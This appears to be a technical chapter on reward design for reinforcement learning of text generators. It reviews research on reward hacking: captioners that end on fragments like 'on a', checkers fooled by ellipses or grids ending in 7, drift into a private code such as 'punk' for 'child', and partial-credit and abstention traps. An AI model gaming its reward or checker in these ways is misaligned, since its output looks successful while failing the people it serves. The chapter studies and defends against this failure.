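Image captioning provides the clearest example of reward hacking with an n-gram score. In *Self-critical Sequence Training for Image Captioning*, Rennie, Marcheret and colleagues (2016) trained captioners on CIDEr-D, a version of CIDEr made harder to game. Their baseline was the score of the caption the policy produces when it always picks the most probable next word. For one of their simpler models, training on CIDEr-D raised CIDEr from 90.9 to 106.3 and also raised BLEU, ROUGE-L and METEOR, another overlap score. Training on METEOR raised METEOR but left the other three scores below those of the supervised model.

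These gains depended on whether the CIDEr calculation included the end token, which a captioner produces to mark a caption as complete. When Rennie and colleagues left it out, fragments such as "with a" and "and a" accounted for most of the gains. Phan, Henter and colleagues (2017) had the same problem with video captions in *Consensus-based Sequence Training for Video Captioning*, where one caption read "a woman is talking to a". They suspected that common word pairs such as "to a" earned credit while the policy struggled to predict where a caption should end.

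An invented example shows how this works. Suppose five people describe a photograph in the same words except the last: "a man rides a horse on a beach", "a man rides a horse on a shore" and so on. Consider only the part of CIDEr-D that compares word pairs, and give each pair a rarity weight:

- 1 for the very common "on a"
- 2 for each pair up to "a horse"
- 3 for "horse on" and for each closing pair, such as "a beach"

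If the end token counts as a word, the last noun and the end token form one more pair, also with a weight of 3. In a caption that stops at "on a", the last pair is "a" and the end token. References almost never contain that pair, so it gets a high weight, here 6.

| Caption | Score without end token | Score with end token |
|---|---|---|
| "a man rides a horse" | 0.60 | 0.43 |
| "a man rides a horse on a" | 0.85 | 0.49 |
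| "a man rides a horse on a beach" | 0.79 | 0.67 |

Without the end token, the unfinished caption scores highest. "On a" matches all five references, while "a beach" matches one and counts as a mismatch with the other four. Adding a noun raises the score only if at least 42% of the references use it. CIDEr-D's length penalty doesn't prevent this, because a caption one word short loses only 1.4% of its score. With the end token included, the unfinished caption ends in a rare pair that matches no reference, and adding any of the five nouns gives a higher score.

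Rennie and colleagues report that counting the end token completely solved the problem, and Phan and colleagues report that doing so substantially prevented it. The reward also has to stop at the first end token. Rennie and colleagues found that models wrote run-on captions when that token went unrewarded.

Guo, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *Improving Reinforcement Learning Based Image Captioning with Natural Language Prior*, measured how common bad endings were. With Rennie's method, they found them in 46.4% of captions from a basic network and 43.7% from one with attention, which lets the network focus on different parts of the image. The attention network's rate was 72.7% on a separate online test. Supervised training produced no bad endings. One caption, "a tall building with a clock tower with a", had a CIDEr score of 160.1, far above the average.

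For the attention network, reward training raised CIDEr from 95.1 to 105.7. Deleting the loose endings lowered it to 100.8, so nearly half of the gain had come from words that made the captions worse.

Guo and colleagues fixed the problem by restricting the policy's choices instead of changing the reward. During training, the policy could choose a word only if it completed a short sequence that occurred at least five times in the training captions. That cut the number of possible next words from more than 9,000 to 56 on average and removed all the bad endings. With four-word sequences, the restricted policy's captions had a CIDEr score of 102.0, slightly higher than the unrestricted policy's captions with their bad endings deleted. In 1,000 comparisons covering 200 images, volunteers preferred the restricted policy's caption 400 times and the unrestricted policy's 251 times, and saw no difference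 in the other 349.

CIDEr training could also improve the content of a caption. Rennie and colleagues tested their captioning models on a picture of a boat in an unlikely place. Among the models with attention, the best caption after supervised training began "a blue of a building with a blue umbrella", and the best after CIDEr training was "a blue boat is sitting on the side of a building". The models without attention failed on the picture after either kind of training.

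### Did the reward cause the gains?

The supervised models gave the words in their boat caption an average probability of about 29% (geometric mean), while the CIDEr-trained models gave the words in theirs about 82%. Choshen, Fox and colleagues (2019) argued in *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation* that this concentration of probability, which they called the peakiness effect, might explain the gains from reward training better than the reward itself does.

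Their argument starts from the small number of outputs sampled during training. A policy that has already learned to translate puts most of its probability on a few words at each position, so the few samples will mostly contain those words. Without a baseline, positive rewards make all of these words more probable. Rare samples of other words would offset this on average, but training may not run long enough to draw them.

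They tested this in a simulation of a single choice among 30,715 tokens. The correct token received a reward of 2, the ten tokens that were initially most probable received 1, and all others received 0. After 100,000 steps, the correct token was the most probable only if it had started second. In a real German–English translator, when the model's first choice was wrong, the correct token ranked fourth or lower about half the time. Training on BLEU raised that translator's score only from 30.31 to 30.73. Giving every translation the same reward instead improved BLEU by a similar amount.

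Kiegeland and Kreutzer (2021), in *Revisiting the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, could not reproduce that last result. They ran reward training both on the collection of translations the policy had already trained on and on a different collection, to which it had to adapt.

| Training | BLEU, familiar data | BLEU, new data |
|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 34.12 | 20.35 |
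| Constant reward | 34.13 | 20.35 |
| BLEU reward, no baseline | 34.24 | 22.62 |
| BLEU reward, average past reward as baseline | 34.40 | 24.53 |
| BLEU reward, five samples compared with each other | 34.68 | 27.08 |
| Supervised training on the new references | not tested | 29.38 |

On the new data, the constant reward more than doubled the average probability of the policy's most likely token but left BLEU unchanged. None of the BLEU rewards raised that probability as much. Concentrating probability on the most likely token therefore can't alone explain the gains. Kiegeland and Kreutzer also found that reward training could move correct tokens up from low ranks, particularly when it used a baseline or sampled more varied outputs.

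The two papers found similar gains on familiar data. Kiegeland and Kreutzer gained at most about half a BLEU point, and Choshen and colleagues gained 0.42 from a BLEU reward. The reward mattered when the policy still had a lot to learn and the training rule could make bad outputs less likely as well as good ones more likely. Both papers measured success in BLEU, so neither shows whether a reader would have noticed the improvement.

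Kiegeland and Kreutzer (last row of the table) used BLEU to simulate a setting where people rate translations but nobody supplies a correct one. When references were available, training directly on them worked better than any reward calculated from them.

### BLEU as a reward for following instructions

GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, so a constant reward has no effect. A random reward still changes the policy but carries no information about quality, so it can serve as a control. Chang and colleagues included this control in their 2025 experiments, which are the strongest evidence in favour of n-gram rewards.

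BLEU had already come close to an 8-billion-parameter reward model in judging chatbot answers. It matched human judgments 74.2% of the time. A 27-billion-parameter reward model did only slightly better, at 75.6% according to the paper's introduction and 77.6% according to its detailed results. Averaging a reward model's score with BLEU computed against a single reference matched human judgments more often than either score alone.

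Chang and colleagues started with 50,000 prompts, most of them writing tasks, and kept for training the 5,000 on which the starting model's answers had the lowest BLEU scores. They then trained three models in several ways. The table shows the average grades another language model gave the trained models' answers on four benchmarks of general instructions.

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
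|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 34.3 | 30.1 | 29.1 |
| GRPO, random reward | 35.3 | 25.8 | not tested |
| GRPO, BLEU reward | 44.6 | 33.8 | 32.2 |
| GRPO, 8-billion-parameter reward model | 45.9 | 36.2 | 31.6 |
| Supervised, one pass | 40.0 | 32.2 | 33.2 |
| Supervised, as many steps as GRPO | 45.8 | 37.7 | 32.1 |

The random reward barely helped the larger Qwen model and harmed the smaller one, so the information in BLEU must have produced the improvement. Training with BLEU came within 1.3 points of training with the reward model on the larger Qwen model and did slightly better on Llama. The fastest version of BLEU scored an answer in less than a thousandth of a second, up to 48 times faster than the reward model, but someone still has to supply the references.

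BLEU compares less favourably with supervised training. With a single pass over the same references, supervised training did worse than BLEU on both Qwen models but better on Llama, where it had the best result. But a pass of GRPO takes many more steps, because each prompt needs eight sampled answers. When Chang and colleagues gave supervised training the same number of steps, it beat BLEU on both Qwen models and almost equalled it on Llama. They point out that no comparison between the two methods is completely fair. Still, the results don't show that a developer with good references gains much by using them as a reward instead of imitating them.

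Two co-authors who had not seen any outputs before also compared 120 pairs of answers from the larger Qwen model, one trained with BLEU and the other with a reward model. One judge rated the BLEU-trained model's answer at least as good in 67.5% of pairs. The other did so in 52.5% and preferred the reward-model-trained model's answer in the remaining 47.5%. The judges agreed only moderately. These results rule out the kind of collapse seen in the ROUGE-trained summaries, but they are too limited to establish that the two rewards are equally good.

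### Facts and habits in BLEU-trained answers

Chang and colleagues found that the larger Qwen model wrote factually careful answers after BLEU training, even though BLEU gives a wrong fact no more weight than a changed synonym. They used VeriScore, which automatically extracts the claims in an answer and searches the web for support. Its overall score depends on both the share of claims that have support and whether the answer makes enough supported claims.

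| Question set | Supervised: overall / supported claims | Reward model: overall / supported claims | BLEU: overall / supported claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| FreshQA | 45.0 / 57.2% | 60.7 / 56.0% | 60.5 / 63.9% |
| LongFact | 81.6 / 82.6% | 87.0 / 81.6% | 89.0 / 84.9% |
| AskHistorians | 51.4 / 48.4% | 50.5 / 45.0% | 54.2 / 49.4% |

The BLEU-trained model had the highest share of supported claims on all three sets. Some margins are small, and the comparison uses the supervised model that had only a single pass. VeriScore also doesn't check whether an answer responds to the question.

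One prompt was a question about the age of the world's oldest verified living person. All three models answered with Kane Tanaka, and each gave a different wrong date of birth for her. The BLEU-trained model added that she was still alive in October 2023, which VeriScore's search did not support. The answers contain many correct statements about her, but the date of birth is a guess, and the age depends on it.

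The models trained with BLEU also often began their answers with "Certainly!", although fewer than 1% of the references did. The larger Qwen model did so in 27.1% of its answers, and the smaller one in 51.6%. Training with the reward model produced "Sure!" even more often. Chang and colleagues suggest that GRPO amplified a slight tendency from the models' original training. In an answer several hundred words long, one unmatched opening word hardly changes BLEU, so the reward does little to discourage it.

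The larger Qwen model's answers were otherwise reasonable in style. They averaged 686 tokens, compared with 947 after one pass of supervised training, and contained less repetition. The model scored 66.7 on a set of creative tasks, close to the 67.2 from training with a reward model and above the 60.4 from supervised training, even though having only one reference per prompt could have made it less inventive.

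These results do not extend to mathematics, where BLEU agreed poorly with reward models even before training. For general instructions, making the model write out its reasoning before answering lowered the benchmark average from 45.3 to 38.6 in a smaller run with 1,000 prompts.

### Why the old failures did not return

Chang and colleagues credit better references, training algorithms and starting models. They varied some of these separately, which gives an idea of how much each matters.

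The choice of references made a large difference. In runs on the 1,000 hardest prompts, the larger Qwen model averaged 45.3 when trained with the original references, about half written by people and half by language models. References from four other language models gave between 41.2 and 42.9. References from Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the strongest models available at the time, gave only 34.6, hardly better than no training. Those references averaged about 670 tokens, while training limited answers to 512. Even an answer at the limit would lose about 27% of its score to the brevity penalty against a reference of average length. A reference apparently has to be good and also resemble something the policy can write. Five references per prompt gave 44.2, no better than the single original one.

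The starting model affects which mistakes the reward has to detect. Asked for headlines about renewable energy, the untrained Qwen model produced a programming exercise partly in Korean, which any overlap score can distinguish from a real attempt at headlines. Google's translator already produced good translations, so the reward depended on small differences between them, which BLEU measures badly. Training also worked better on prompts where the model's answers started further from the references. Training on the 1,000 prompts with the furthest answers gave 45.3, compared with 40.7 for 1,000 random prompts. The prompts with the closest answers gave 33.4, slightly below the untrained model.

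Llama needed more preparation, so Chang and colleagues first gave it a supervised pass over all 50,000 prompts to teach it to handle chat requests. Training it with BLEU as the reward then added only 3.1 points.

Length probably helps too. Adding a loose "on a" can substantially change the score of a seven-word caption, which has only six word pairs, but gains almost nothing in a 300-word answer, which has 299. Long answers also tend to repeat the facts they depend on. In the question about the world's population, the figure 6.1 appeared in both the English and the Ukrainian parts of the reference, so a correct answer had several chances to match it. A detail that appears only once, such as a date of birth, has only one chance to match, and its effect on the score shrinks as the answer gets longer.

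The main BLEU runs were also shorter. They went through 5,000 prompts once, in 1,250 steps, while Rennie and colleagues made many passes over more than 113,000 images. In a short run, a policy has less chance to learn that an unfinished phrase or a stray common word is rewarded. Chang and colleagues say they did not fully explore training time, so longer training with BLEU might still produce these faults.

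## Building a reward for task completion

An n-gram reward needs only references and a formula, but for a task-completion reward, a developer has to decide what counts as success, how to check for it, how to score different kinds of failure and how heavily to penalize a wrong answer. A mistake in any of these can produce a policy that scores well without doing the task, so the developer should look for loopholes before training starts.

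### Stating the outcome

The design starts with what should happen once someone uses the text. In the train example, the customer should board the next train to Cambridge. For that, the reply has to give the right time and platform, but it doesn't have to contain the word "leaves".

The requirements should also rule out replies that contain the right facts but don't help. If the correct departure time is 9:15, a program that searches the reply for "9:15" would accept both "The train leaves at 9:15 or 9:45" and a complete timetable. A better requirement is that the reply gives exactly one departure time, the correct one.

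Requirements can also be too strict. *SecureCodeRL* (Sijwali and Saha, 2026) describes programs that calculate the right number but print it with a label, such as "Result: 14" where the test expects "14". Rejecting that output makes sense only if another program, rather than a person, will read it. In the paper's tests of three code-writing models on competition problems, about 60% of the failures were wrong outputs and another 25% were programs that printed nothing, often because they never printed the value they had calculated.

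### Choosing a checker

The checker decides whether the outcome happened. It can be a program, another model or a person.

| Checker | Main cost | What it detects | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit tests | Writing tests and running code safely | Wrong results on the tested inputs | Faults on other inputs, unreadable code |
| Database state | A working copy of the booking system | Whether the right booking exists | What the policy told the customer |
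| Final answer | A known answer for every input | Whether the answer matches | Bad reasoning, lucky guesses |
| Frozen listener | Running a second model on each output | Whether that model can act on the text | Whether a person could |
| Simulated user | Running a model at every turn | Whether a conversation reaches its goal | Confusion or impatience in real customers |
| People | Wages and time | Whether real readers succeed | Facts they can't verify |

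A program can check outputs quickly and consistently, but only for what its author specified. In *Execution-based Code Generation using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Shojaee, Jain and colleagues (2023) trained a model to complete Python functions for which they had no unit tests. Their system, PPOCoder, rewarded code for compiling and for having a structure similar to the reference code. The share of completions that compiled rose from 52.1% to 97.7%, while the share that matched the reference exactly stayed at 42.6%. Correct code can differ from the reference, so more of the completions may have worked, but compiling doesn't show that they did.

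A database check has a different gap because it doesn't cover what the policy tells the customer. A policy could book the right table for 7 p.m. and tell the customer 8 p.m., and the database would still show a successful booking. If the customer needs accurate information as well as a booking, the checker has to examine the reply too.

A frozen listener is a model whose parameters stay fixed while the policy trains, which prevents the two models from adapting to each other and developing a private code. But the policy can still learn wording that this listener interprets correctly and a person would not. A simulated user can have the same problem over a whole conversation, and it may keep answering questions that would make a real customer give up.

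Human judgment is the most direct way to evaluate text written for people, but training requires far more judgments than people can practically provide. In *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran 768 training steps with 64 problems per step and 16 programs per problem, or 786,432 programs in total. Checking them by hand at a minute each would take over 13,000 hours. Developers therefore often have people label a smaller sample and train a model to imitate their judgments, which introduces additional errors.

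### Pass/fail and sparse reward

The simplest scale gives 1 for success and 0 for everything else. It matches the goal exactly, but a GRPO group whose outputs all fail, or all succeed, teaches the policy nothing. If each output succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of this in a group of $G$ outputs is

$$p^G + (1-p)^G$$

At a 5% success rate, 66% of groups of eight are wasted in this way, compared with 4% of groups of 64. *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (Nie, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves that, for a given average success rate, the share of wasted groups is lowest when all inputs are equally hard.

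Researchers trained a 9-billion-parameter model on school mathematics problems. In one run with groups of four answers, 55% of groups were all wrong and 14.5% were all right, so only about 30% contributed to training. Over seven runs, accuracy rose only from 25.5% to 28.4%. With groups of eight, accuracy reached 81.7%.

It also helped to use a fixed baseline. Nie and colleagues gave every correct answer an advantage of +1 and every wrong answer −1, regardless of the other answers in the group. When all the answers are wrong, training makes them all less likely, which moves probability towards answers the policy has not sampled. Accuracy reached 73.8% with groups of four and 85.8% with groups of eight. A developer can therefore reduce the problem of sparse reward without changing what counts as success.

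*Train Less, Learn More* (2026) reports a strong negative correlation (−0.86) between the share of problems on which every attempt fails and a model's performance. This correlation is weaker evidence of harm, since a worse model naturally fails every attempt on more problems.

### What partial credit pays for

A graded reward gives different scores to different kinds of failure. PPOCoder gives +1 to a program that passes all its tests, −0.3 if it fails any test, −0.6 if it crashes and −1 if it doesn't compile. Sijwali and Saha use a finer scale, with 0.2 for code that parses, 0.4 if it also runs without an error, and 0.6 if it prints anything. The remaining 0.4 depends on the share of tests passed.

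GRPO's advantages don't change if we add a constant to every reward or multiply every reward by the same positive number. We can therefore rescale PPOCoder's rewards to run from 0 to 1, which makes them easier to compare with the others.

| Program | Pass/fail | Share of tests passed | PPOCoder, rescaled | Sijwali and Saha |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doesn't compile or parse | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Crashes | 0 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
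| Runs but prints nothing | 0 | 0 | 0.35 | 0.40 |
| Prints something, fails every test | 0 | 0 | 0.35 | 0.60 |
| Passes half the tests | 0 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.80 |
| Passes every test | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Partial credit can make a safe failure more attractive than a serious attempt. Suppose a one-line program prints "0" and passes no tests. A serious attempt passes every test with probability $s$ and otherwise crashes. Under Sijwali and Saha's scale, the attempt has the higher expected reward only if

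$$s + 0.2(1-s) > 0.6, \quad\text{so}\quad s > 0.5$$

Under the PPOCoder scale, $s$ has to exceed only about 0.19. Under pass/fail, any chance of success makes the attempt worthwhile.

GRPO can magnify the problem. If seven programs in a group crash and the eighth uselessly prints "0", the eighth gets an advantage of +2.65 under either graded scale, as much as a lone correct program would. Making the partial credit smaller doesn't help in such a group, because GRPO's advantages don't depend on the scale of the rewards.

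The evidence that partial credit helps is limited. Sijwali and Saha tested their models on only 20 problems. The best model wrote valid code for 60% of them, up from 45% after supervised training, but its code passed at least one test on only one problem. They did not compare it with a model trained on a pass/fail reward. Shojaee and colleagues found that the compiler's signal alone improved Java-to-Python translation only slightly, and that adding structural similarity to a reference helped more.

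Li and colleagues trained three models with each of two rewards, pass/fail and partial credit for the share of tests passed, keeping everything else the same. Their main model learned faster early on with partial credit, but its final success rates on a single attempt were 40.6% with pass/fail and 40.9% with partial credit. With 16 attempts per problem, it solved 57.6% of problems when trained with pass/fail and 55.6% with partial credit. Another model did better with pass/fail even on a single attempt, succeeding 46.4% of the time compared with 44.2%.

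The reason was that passing more tests did not reliably mean a program was closer to being correct. The scores did vary, since nearly half of the programs in groups with unequal rewards got intermediate scores. One problem asked for a grid in which each entry is the product of all the other entries. A program that multiplied everything and then divided passed 84% of the tests before the numbers grew so large that it ran out of time. A program with a more useful approach but a logical error scored lower, so training pushed the policy towards the first approach, which could not lead to a correct program.

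To see how common this was, Li and colleagues took 392 problems on which every sampled program had failed and asked a language model to classify the failures. In 318 of them, some programs were nearly correct and others used an unproductive approach. In 36.5% of those 318, the best-scoring unproductive program passed more tests than the best-scoring nearly correct one. They also found that an update on each group hardly changed the probability of a known correct solution. Using partial credit for the first third of training and pass/fail afterwards gave a 40.6% success rate on a single attempt, no better than using pass/fail throughout.

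These results favour starting with a pass/fail reward and handling sparse reward with larger groups, easier inputs or a fixed baseline. If a developer does use partial credit, it should reward intermediate steps that lead towards success, not steps that only resemble it.

### Pricing wrong answers

Another fault of pass/fail, shared with BLEU, is that it rewards guessing. Suppose the policy is asked which of $k$ equally likely values is right and can't find out. A guess earns $1/k$ on average, while "I don't know" earns 0. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues prove more generally in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that abstaining is never the best choice when only correct answers earn credit. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know".

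The remedy is to make a wrong answer cost $\lambda$, leaving abstention at 0. A guess then earns

$$\frac{1}{k} - \lambda\,\frac{k-1}{k}$$

on average, which is negative when

$$\lambda > \frac{1}{k-1}$$

With two possible platforms, silence is better than guessing once the penalty exceeds 1. With four platforms the threshold is 1/3, and with 20 possible departure times it is about 0.05, so a small penalty is enough to discourage wild guesses.

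Deterring educated guesses requires a larger penalty. If the policy has a probability $q$ of being right, answering has a higher expected reward than not answering when $q > \lambda/(1+\lambda)$. To make the policy answer only above a confidence of $t$, the designer sets $\lambda = t/(1-t)$. In the earlier example, 70% of trains left from platform 4, so a policy would keep writing "platform 4" unless the penalty exceeded $0.7/0.3 \approx 2.3$. The right penalty depends on how much harm giving a wrong platform does compared with giving none.

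The three train replies show how the penalty changes GRPO's advantages.

| Output | Pass/fail | Penalty of 1 | Penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, wrong time | −0.71 | −1.22 | −1.37 |
| B, right time and platform | +1.41 | +1.22 | +0.98 |
| C, no time | −0.71 | 0 | +0.39 |

With a penalty of 3, training makes the reply without a time more likely, even though the policy can write the correct reply. Too much of this training can produce a policy that never answers. *KARL* (2026) describes such an "abstention trap" under rewards of +1, 0 and −1. Early in training, many groups contained only wrong answers and abstentions, and in those groups abstaining always scored best.

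*Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) explains why the policy may not recover. Its tendency to answer partly carries over from one question to another, so failures on hard questions also make it less likely to answer easy ones. Once it almost always abstains, it rarely samples a correct answer that could reverse the trend, and the KL penalty's pull towards the starting model fades. On 500 questions that a small model could answer, the median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to below 0.01 within ten training steps. When the researchers forced the model to answer, it was still right at least 94% of the time.

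This collapse can happen only if answering every question loses points on average, which a developer can check in advance. With a penalty of 3, this means the starting policy's success rate on the training questions is below 75%.

Che and colleagues also found that GRPO can cancel the chosen penalty. If seven of eight outputs abstain, the eighth gets +2.65 if it is right and −2.65 if it is wrong, whether the penalty is 1 or 9. In that situation the policy learns to answer whenever it is more than 50% confident.

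One correction is to penalize unnecessary abstention. *Abstain-R1* (2026) compared penalties of 0, 0.5 and 1 for abstaining on answerable questions. Without a penalty, accuracy on those questions fell sharply and refusals rose, and the largest penalty worked best. This method requires knowing which questions the policy could answer. If the designer instead applies a penalty $a$ to every abstention, answering has the higher expected reward when confidence is above $(\lambda-a)/(1+\lambda)$, so setting $a$ equal to $\lambda$ brings back the incentive to guess.

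Che and colleagues propose making the policy answer every question during training and report a confidence $c$ between 0 and 1. With $Y=1$ for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

$$\alpha Y + 1 - (Y-c)^2, \qquad \alpha > 1$$

The squared term is highest on average when $c$ equals the true chance of being right. Without the first term, the policy could increase its reward by deliberately answering hard questions badly and reporting low confidence. The developer then withholds low-confidence answers when the system is in use. In tests, this improved both accuracy and the share of questions answered, although the confidence came from the model's internal activity instead of its written output.

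This approach also lets the developer change the threshold later. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) points out that each value of a fixed penalty gives only one trade-off between accuracy and the share of questions answered. Kalai and colleagues suggest stating the required confidence in the prompt, so that one model can learn to follow different thresholds.

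### Looking for loopholes

Even with sensible reward values, a checker can accept wrong outputs. Pang, Padmakumar and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Gaming in Conditional Text Generation*, studied checkers trained on labelled examples and identified three causes of such errors. Several of their experiments used Sudoku, written as a sequence of digits, because a simple program can tell whether a completed grid is valid.

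**Wrong labels.** The researchers trained a checker on a million grids, including 500 invalid grids labelled as valid. All 500 ended in 7, and no other grid did. The checker was 99.3% accurate on test data but accepted all 1,000 new invalid grids that ended in 7. After reinforcement learning, about 85% of the policy's grids ended in 7. The average reward exceeded 0.8, but fewer than 15% of the grids were valid, compared with 74.7% from a supervised model.

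**Misleading patterns in correct labels.** A checker can learn to reward a feature that usually accompanies good text but doesn't make it good. Pang and colleagues trained a translation checker on translations in which experts had marked the errors. The experts marked 98.3% of ellipses ("...") as free of error, and a policy trained with this checker put ellipses in more than three quarters of its translations. In another run, the policy learned to insert the word "conduct", as in "have been able to conduct the evidence".

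A checker is unpredictable on text unlike its training data. One checker tested whether a summary was faithful to several news articles. The shortest summary in its training data had seven tokens, but over 90% of the trained policy's summaries had two or fewer. A frozen listener trained only on ordinary descriptions has the same weakness.

High accuracy on a test set is therefore weak evidence that a checker will work well as a reward, because the test set contains few of the outputs that expose the checker's errors and training makes those outputs common. A KL penalty may not prevent this, since the ellipses spread despite a penalty with a weight of 0.1. Pang and colleagues recommend having people repeatedly label the policy's newest outputs and retraining the checker on them. For translation, the labeling may require bilingual speakers or professional translators, which limits how often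 a developer can afford to do it.

A developer can easily find some loopholes before training by giving the checker an empty reply, a two-word reply, a copy of the input, a list of every possible answer, and one phrase repeated many times. If any of these scores well, the policy might also find that loophole. Checkers for generated code need similar testing, because a program can pass a fixed set of tests by handling only those inputs.

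### Freedom of wording

A task-completion reward is meant to score a reply by whether it completes the task, regardless of wording. A well-built checker therefore gives the full score to reply B, which BLEU ranked last, and lets the policy learn wordings that no reference contains.

If the checker only extracts the two facts, "cambridge 9:15 platform 4 train train" also gets the full reward. Training can still change the wording, because an odd phrase that happens to appear in successful replies becomes more likely along with the facts. Over many updates, this can contribute to language drift.

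A designer can add requirements for grammar or readability, but should first consider which differences in wording matter to the reader. If the reader is a program that expects "14", the output may need to be exactly those two characters. A passenger can use many different sentences, but not a string of keywords that only the checker can interpret.

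## What policies trained only on task completion have learned to write

Small networks trained only on task completion have drifted into broken English and changed the meanings of some words. Large language models rewarded for correct final answers have stayed more readable, at least the open ones that outsiders can test. But they sometimes mix languages, leave out steps or write passages that people can't follow.

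### English that only the listener can read

Programs trained to negotiate had already drifted away from English in earlier experiments, but in a negotiation it is hard to say what a given message should have been. Lee, Cho and Kiela (2019), in *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding*, built a test without that difficulty. A policy translates a French image caption into English, and a listener translates the English into German. The policy's reward is the log-probability that the listener gives to the correct German caption:

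$$r = \log p_{\text{listener}}(\text{German caption} \mid \text{English message})$$

Every image also has a correct English caption, which Lee and colleagues used only to calculate the BLEU of the policy's messages. BLEU therefore measures the drift in this experiment without affecting what the policy learns.

Both networks began with supervised training on translated talks. The policy then trained on its reward, while the listener kept learning to translate whatever messages the policy sent. The table also includes two additions to the reward, a language-model term and an image term.

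| System | BLEU of the English message | BLEU of the German result |
|---|---|---|
| Before reward training | 27.18 | 16.30 |
| Only the listener trained further | 27.18 | 22.37 |
| Both trained, task reward only | 12.38 | 24.51 |
| Task reward and image term | 14.20 | 26.23 |
| Task reward and language-model term | 21.63 | 26.88 |
| Task reward and both terms | 23.65 | 27.87 |
| Direct French–German translator | none | 30.73 |

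Training with the task reward alone raised the German score by 8.2 points but cut the English message's BLEU by more than half. Most of the German gain did not require the English to drift. Training only the listener raised the German score by 6.1 points, and changing the English as well added another 2.1.

The policy's messages are ungrammatical and repetitive, so harmless paraphrase does not explain the lower BLEU. For a picture of an old man in a black jacket looking at a table, the policy wrote "a old teaching black watching on the table table table table table table". The listener's German still described an older man in a black shirt looking at the table, although the word "man" does not appear in the message.

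The policy repeated "table" because the reward did not encourage it to end a message. Messages grew so long that Lee and colleagues had to cap them at the length of the French caption. The policy also used common words much less often than before, possibly because those words do little to distinguish one caption from another.

Some words took on new meanings. The English reference contains "child" for 35 of the test captions. One trained policy wrote "punk" in 15 of these, and the listener translated it into the German for "child". Nothing in the training data linked the two words, so the networks must have developed this use during reward training. A person reading "a punk sits" would misunderstand it, but the reward was as high as if the policy had written "child".

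### Why fluent English did not secure the meaning

Lee and colleagues tried to prevent the drift by adding two terms to the reward:

$$r = \log p_{\text{listener}}(\text{German} \mid \text{message}) + \beta_1 \log p_{\text{LM}}(\text{message}) + \beta_2 \log p_{\text{image}}(\text{image} \mid \text{message})$$

The language-model term is higher when the message is more probable under a separate model trained on ordinary English. Adding this term raised the English BLEU from 12.38 to 21.63, but it depends only on the message, so a fluent sentence gets the same score whether or not it has anything to do with the French. In an invented example, the intended message is that there are two elephants and a lion, and the policy writes "democracy is a political system". If the listener has learned to translate that sentence into a German sentence about elephants, the policy scores well on both terms.

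The trained policies show a milder form of this. On a set of held-out talks, Lee and colleagues counted how often the policy produced the words in the English reference, grouped by word type.

| Type of word | Task reward only | With language-model term | With both terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to" | 22% | 55% | 62% |
| Articles and similar words | 57% | 72% | 74% |
| Nouns | 38% | 39% | 43% |
| Verbs | 17% | 18% | 26% |
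| Adjectives | 32% | 21% | 33% |

The language-model term brought back the grammatical words, had almost no effect on nouns and verbs, and made adjectives rarer. In the caption about the old man, the policy now wrote a nearly grammatical sentence but left out that the jacket was black. In a small case of reward hacking, it also scattered quotation marks through its messages, because they are common in the text that the language model had learned from.

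The image term is higher when a model trained to match captions with pictures can match the message to the right image. This ties the words to something outside the exchange between policy and listener. With both terms, the policy wrote "an old man in a black jacket looking on the table", and Lee and colleagues found no more cases like "punk". The image term alone did little to improve the English, because a matching model can recognise an image from a jumble of relevant words.

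The German result also improved as the English recovered, so readable language did not hurt task performance in this experiment. The listener already knew how to translate English before reward training began, and messages in ordinary English probably gave it less to relearn.

The networks were small, and the remedy requires pictures that show what the message is about. A photograph can't confirm that a train leaves at 9:15, so a designer would need another way to check the meaning of words that convey that kind of fact.

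### Listeners who learn along with the speaker

The listener in the translation game kept adapting to the policy. Lazaridou and colleagues compared an adapting listener with a frozen one in their game of picking out an image from a pair, then had people take the listener's place. The figures below are for pairs of similar images, and guessing would succeed half the time.

| Speaker | Joint listener's success | People's success after joint training | People's success after training with a frozen listener |
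|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward only, no captions | 98% | 50% | not tested |
| Captions only, no task reward | 77% | 78% | no reward training |
| Captioner retrained on the reward | 82% | 62% | not tested |
| The same with a KL penalty | 79% | 69% | 75% |
| Captioning and reward trained together | 94% | 71% | 68% |
| Fixed captioner, learned choice of caption | 92% | 81% | 86% |
| The same with a model of the listener | 83% | 86% | 87% |

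A speaker that had never seen a caption communicated almost perfectly with its partner but not at all with people. Starting from a captioner helped, but people did worse with every method that let the reward change the captioner than they had with the original captions. A frozen listener appeared to help the captioner trained with the KL penalty, though people still did no better than with the original captioner. It did not help when captioning and reward training ran together. Each human figure comes from about 400 judgments, so differences of a few points may be due to chance.

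The two methods at the bottom of the table protect the language by using a captioner with fixed parameters. It generates 20 captions, and the reward trains only a small network that chooses among them. In the second version, that network also estimates which image a listener would pick on hearing each caption. The policy can therefore learn which caption suits the pair, but it cannot invent words. It also can never write something better than the captioner's captions.

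Lazaridou and colleagues sort language drift into three kinds. Structural drift damages fluency and grammar, as when one retrained captioner wrote "it is camping camping". Semantic drift detaches words from what they normally describe. One speaker wrote "tree" for the ground, much as the translator wrote "punk" for a child. Pragmatic drift is harder to notice because the sentence can be fluent and true while the speaker and listener give it an additional meaning that a person would not.

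The researchers isolated pragmatic drift by letting the speaker choose only among captions that people had written for the target image. When the reward trained only the choice of caption, the joint listener identified the target 88% of the time and people did so 92% of the time. When the reward also trained both players' image-processing networks, the joint listener's accuracy rose to 96% and people's fell to 88%. In one case the speaker chose "Mike has a hat", which was true of both pictures. The listener still picked the right one, presumably because the two networks had learned to associate the sentence with some other feature of the target.

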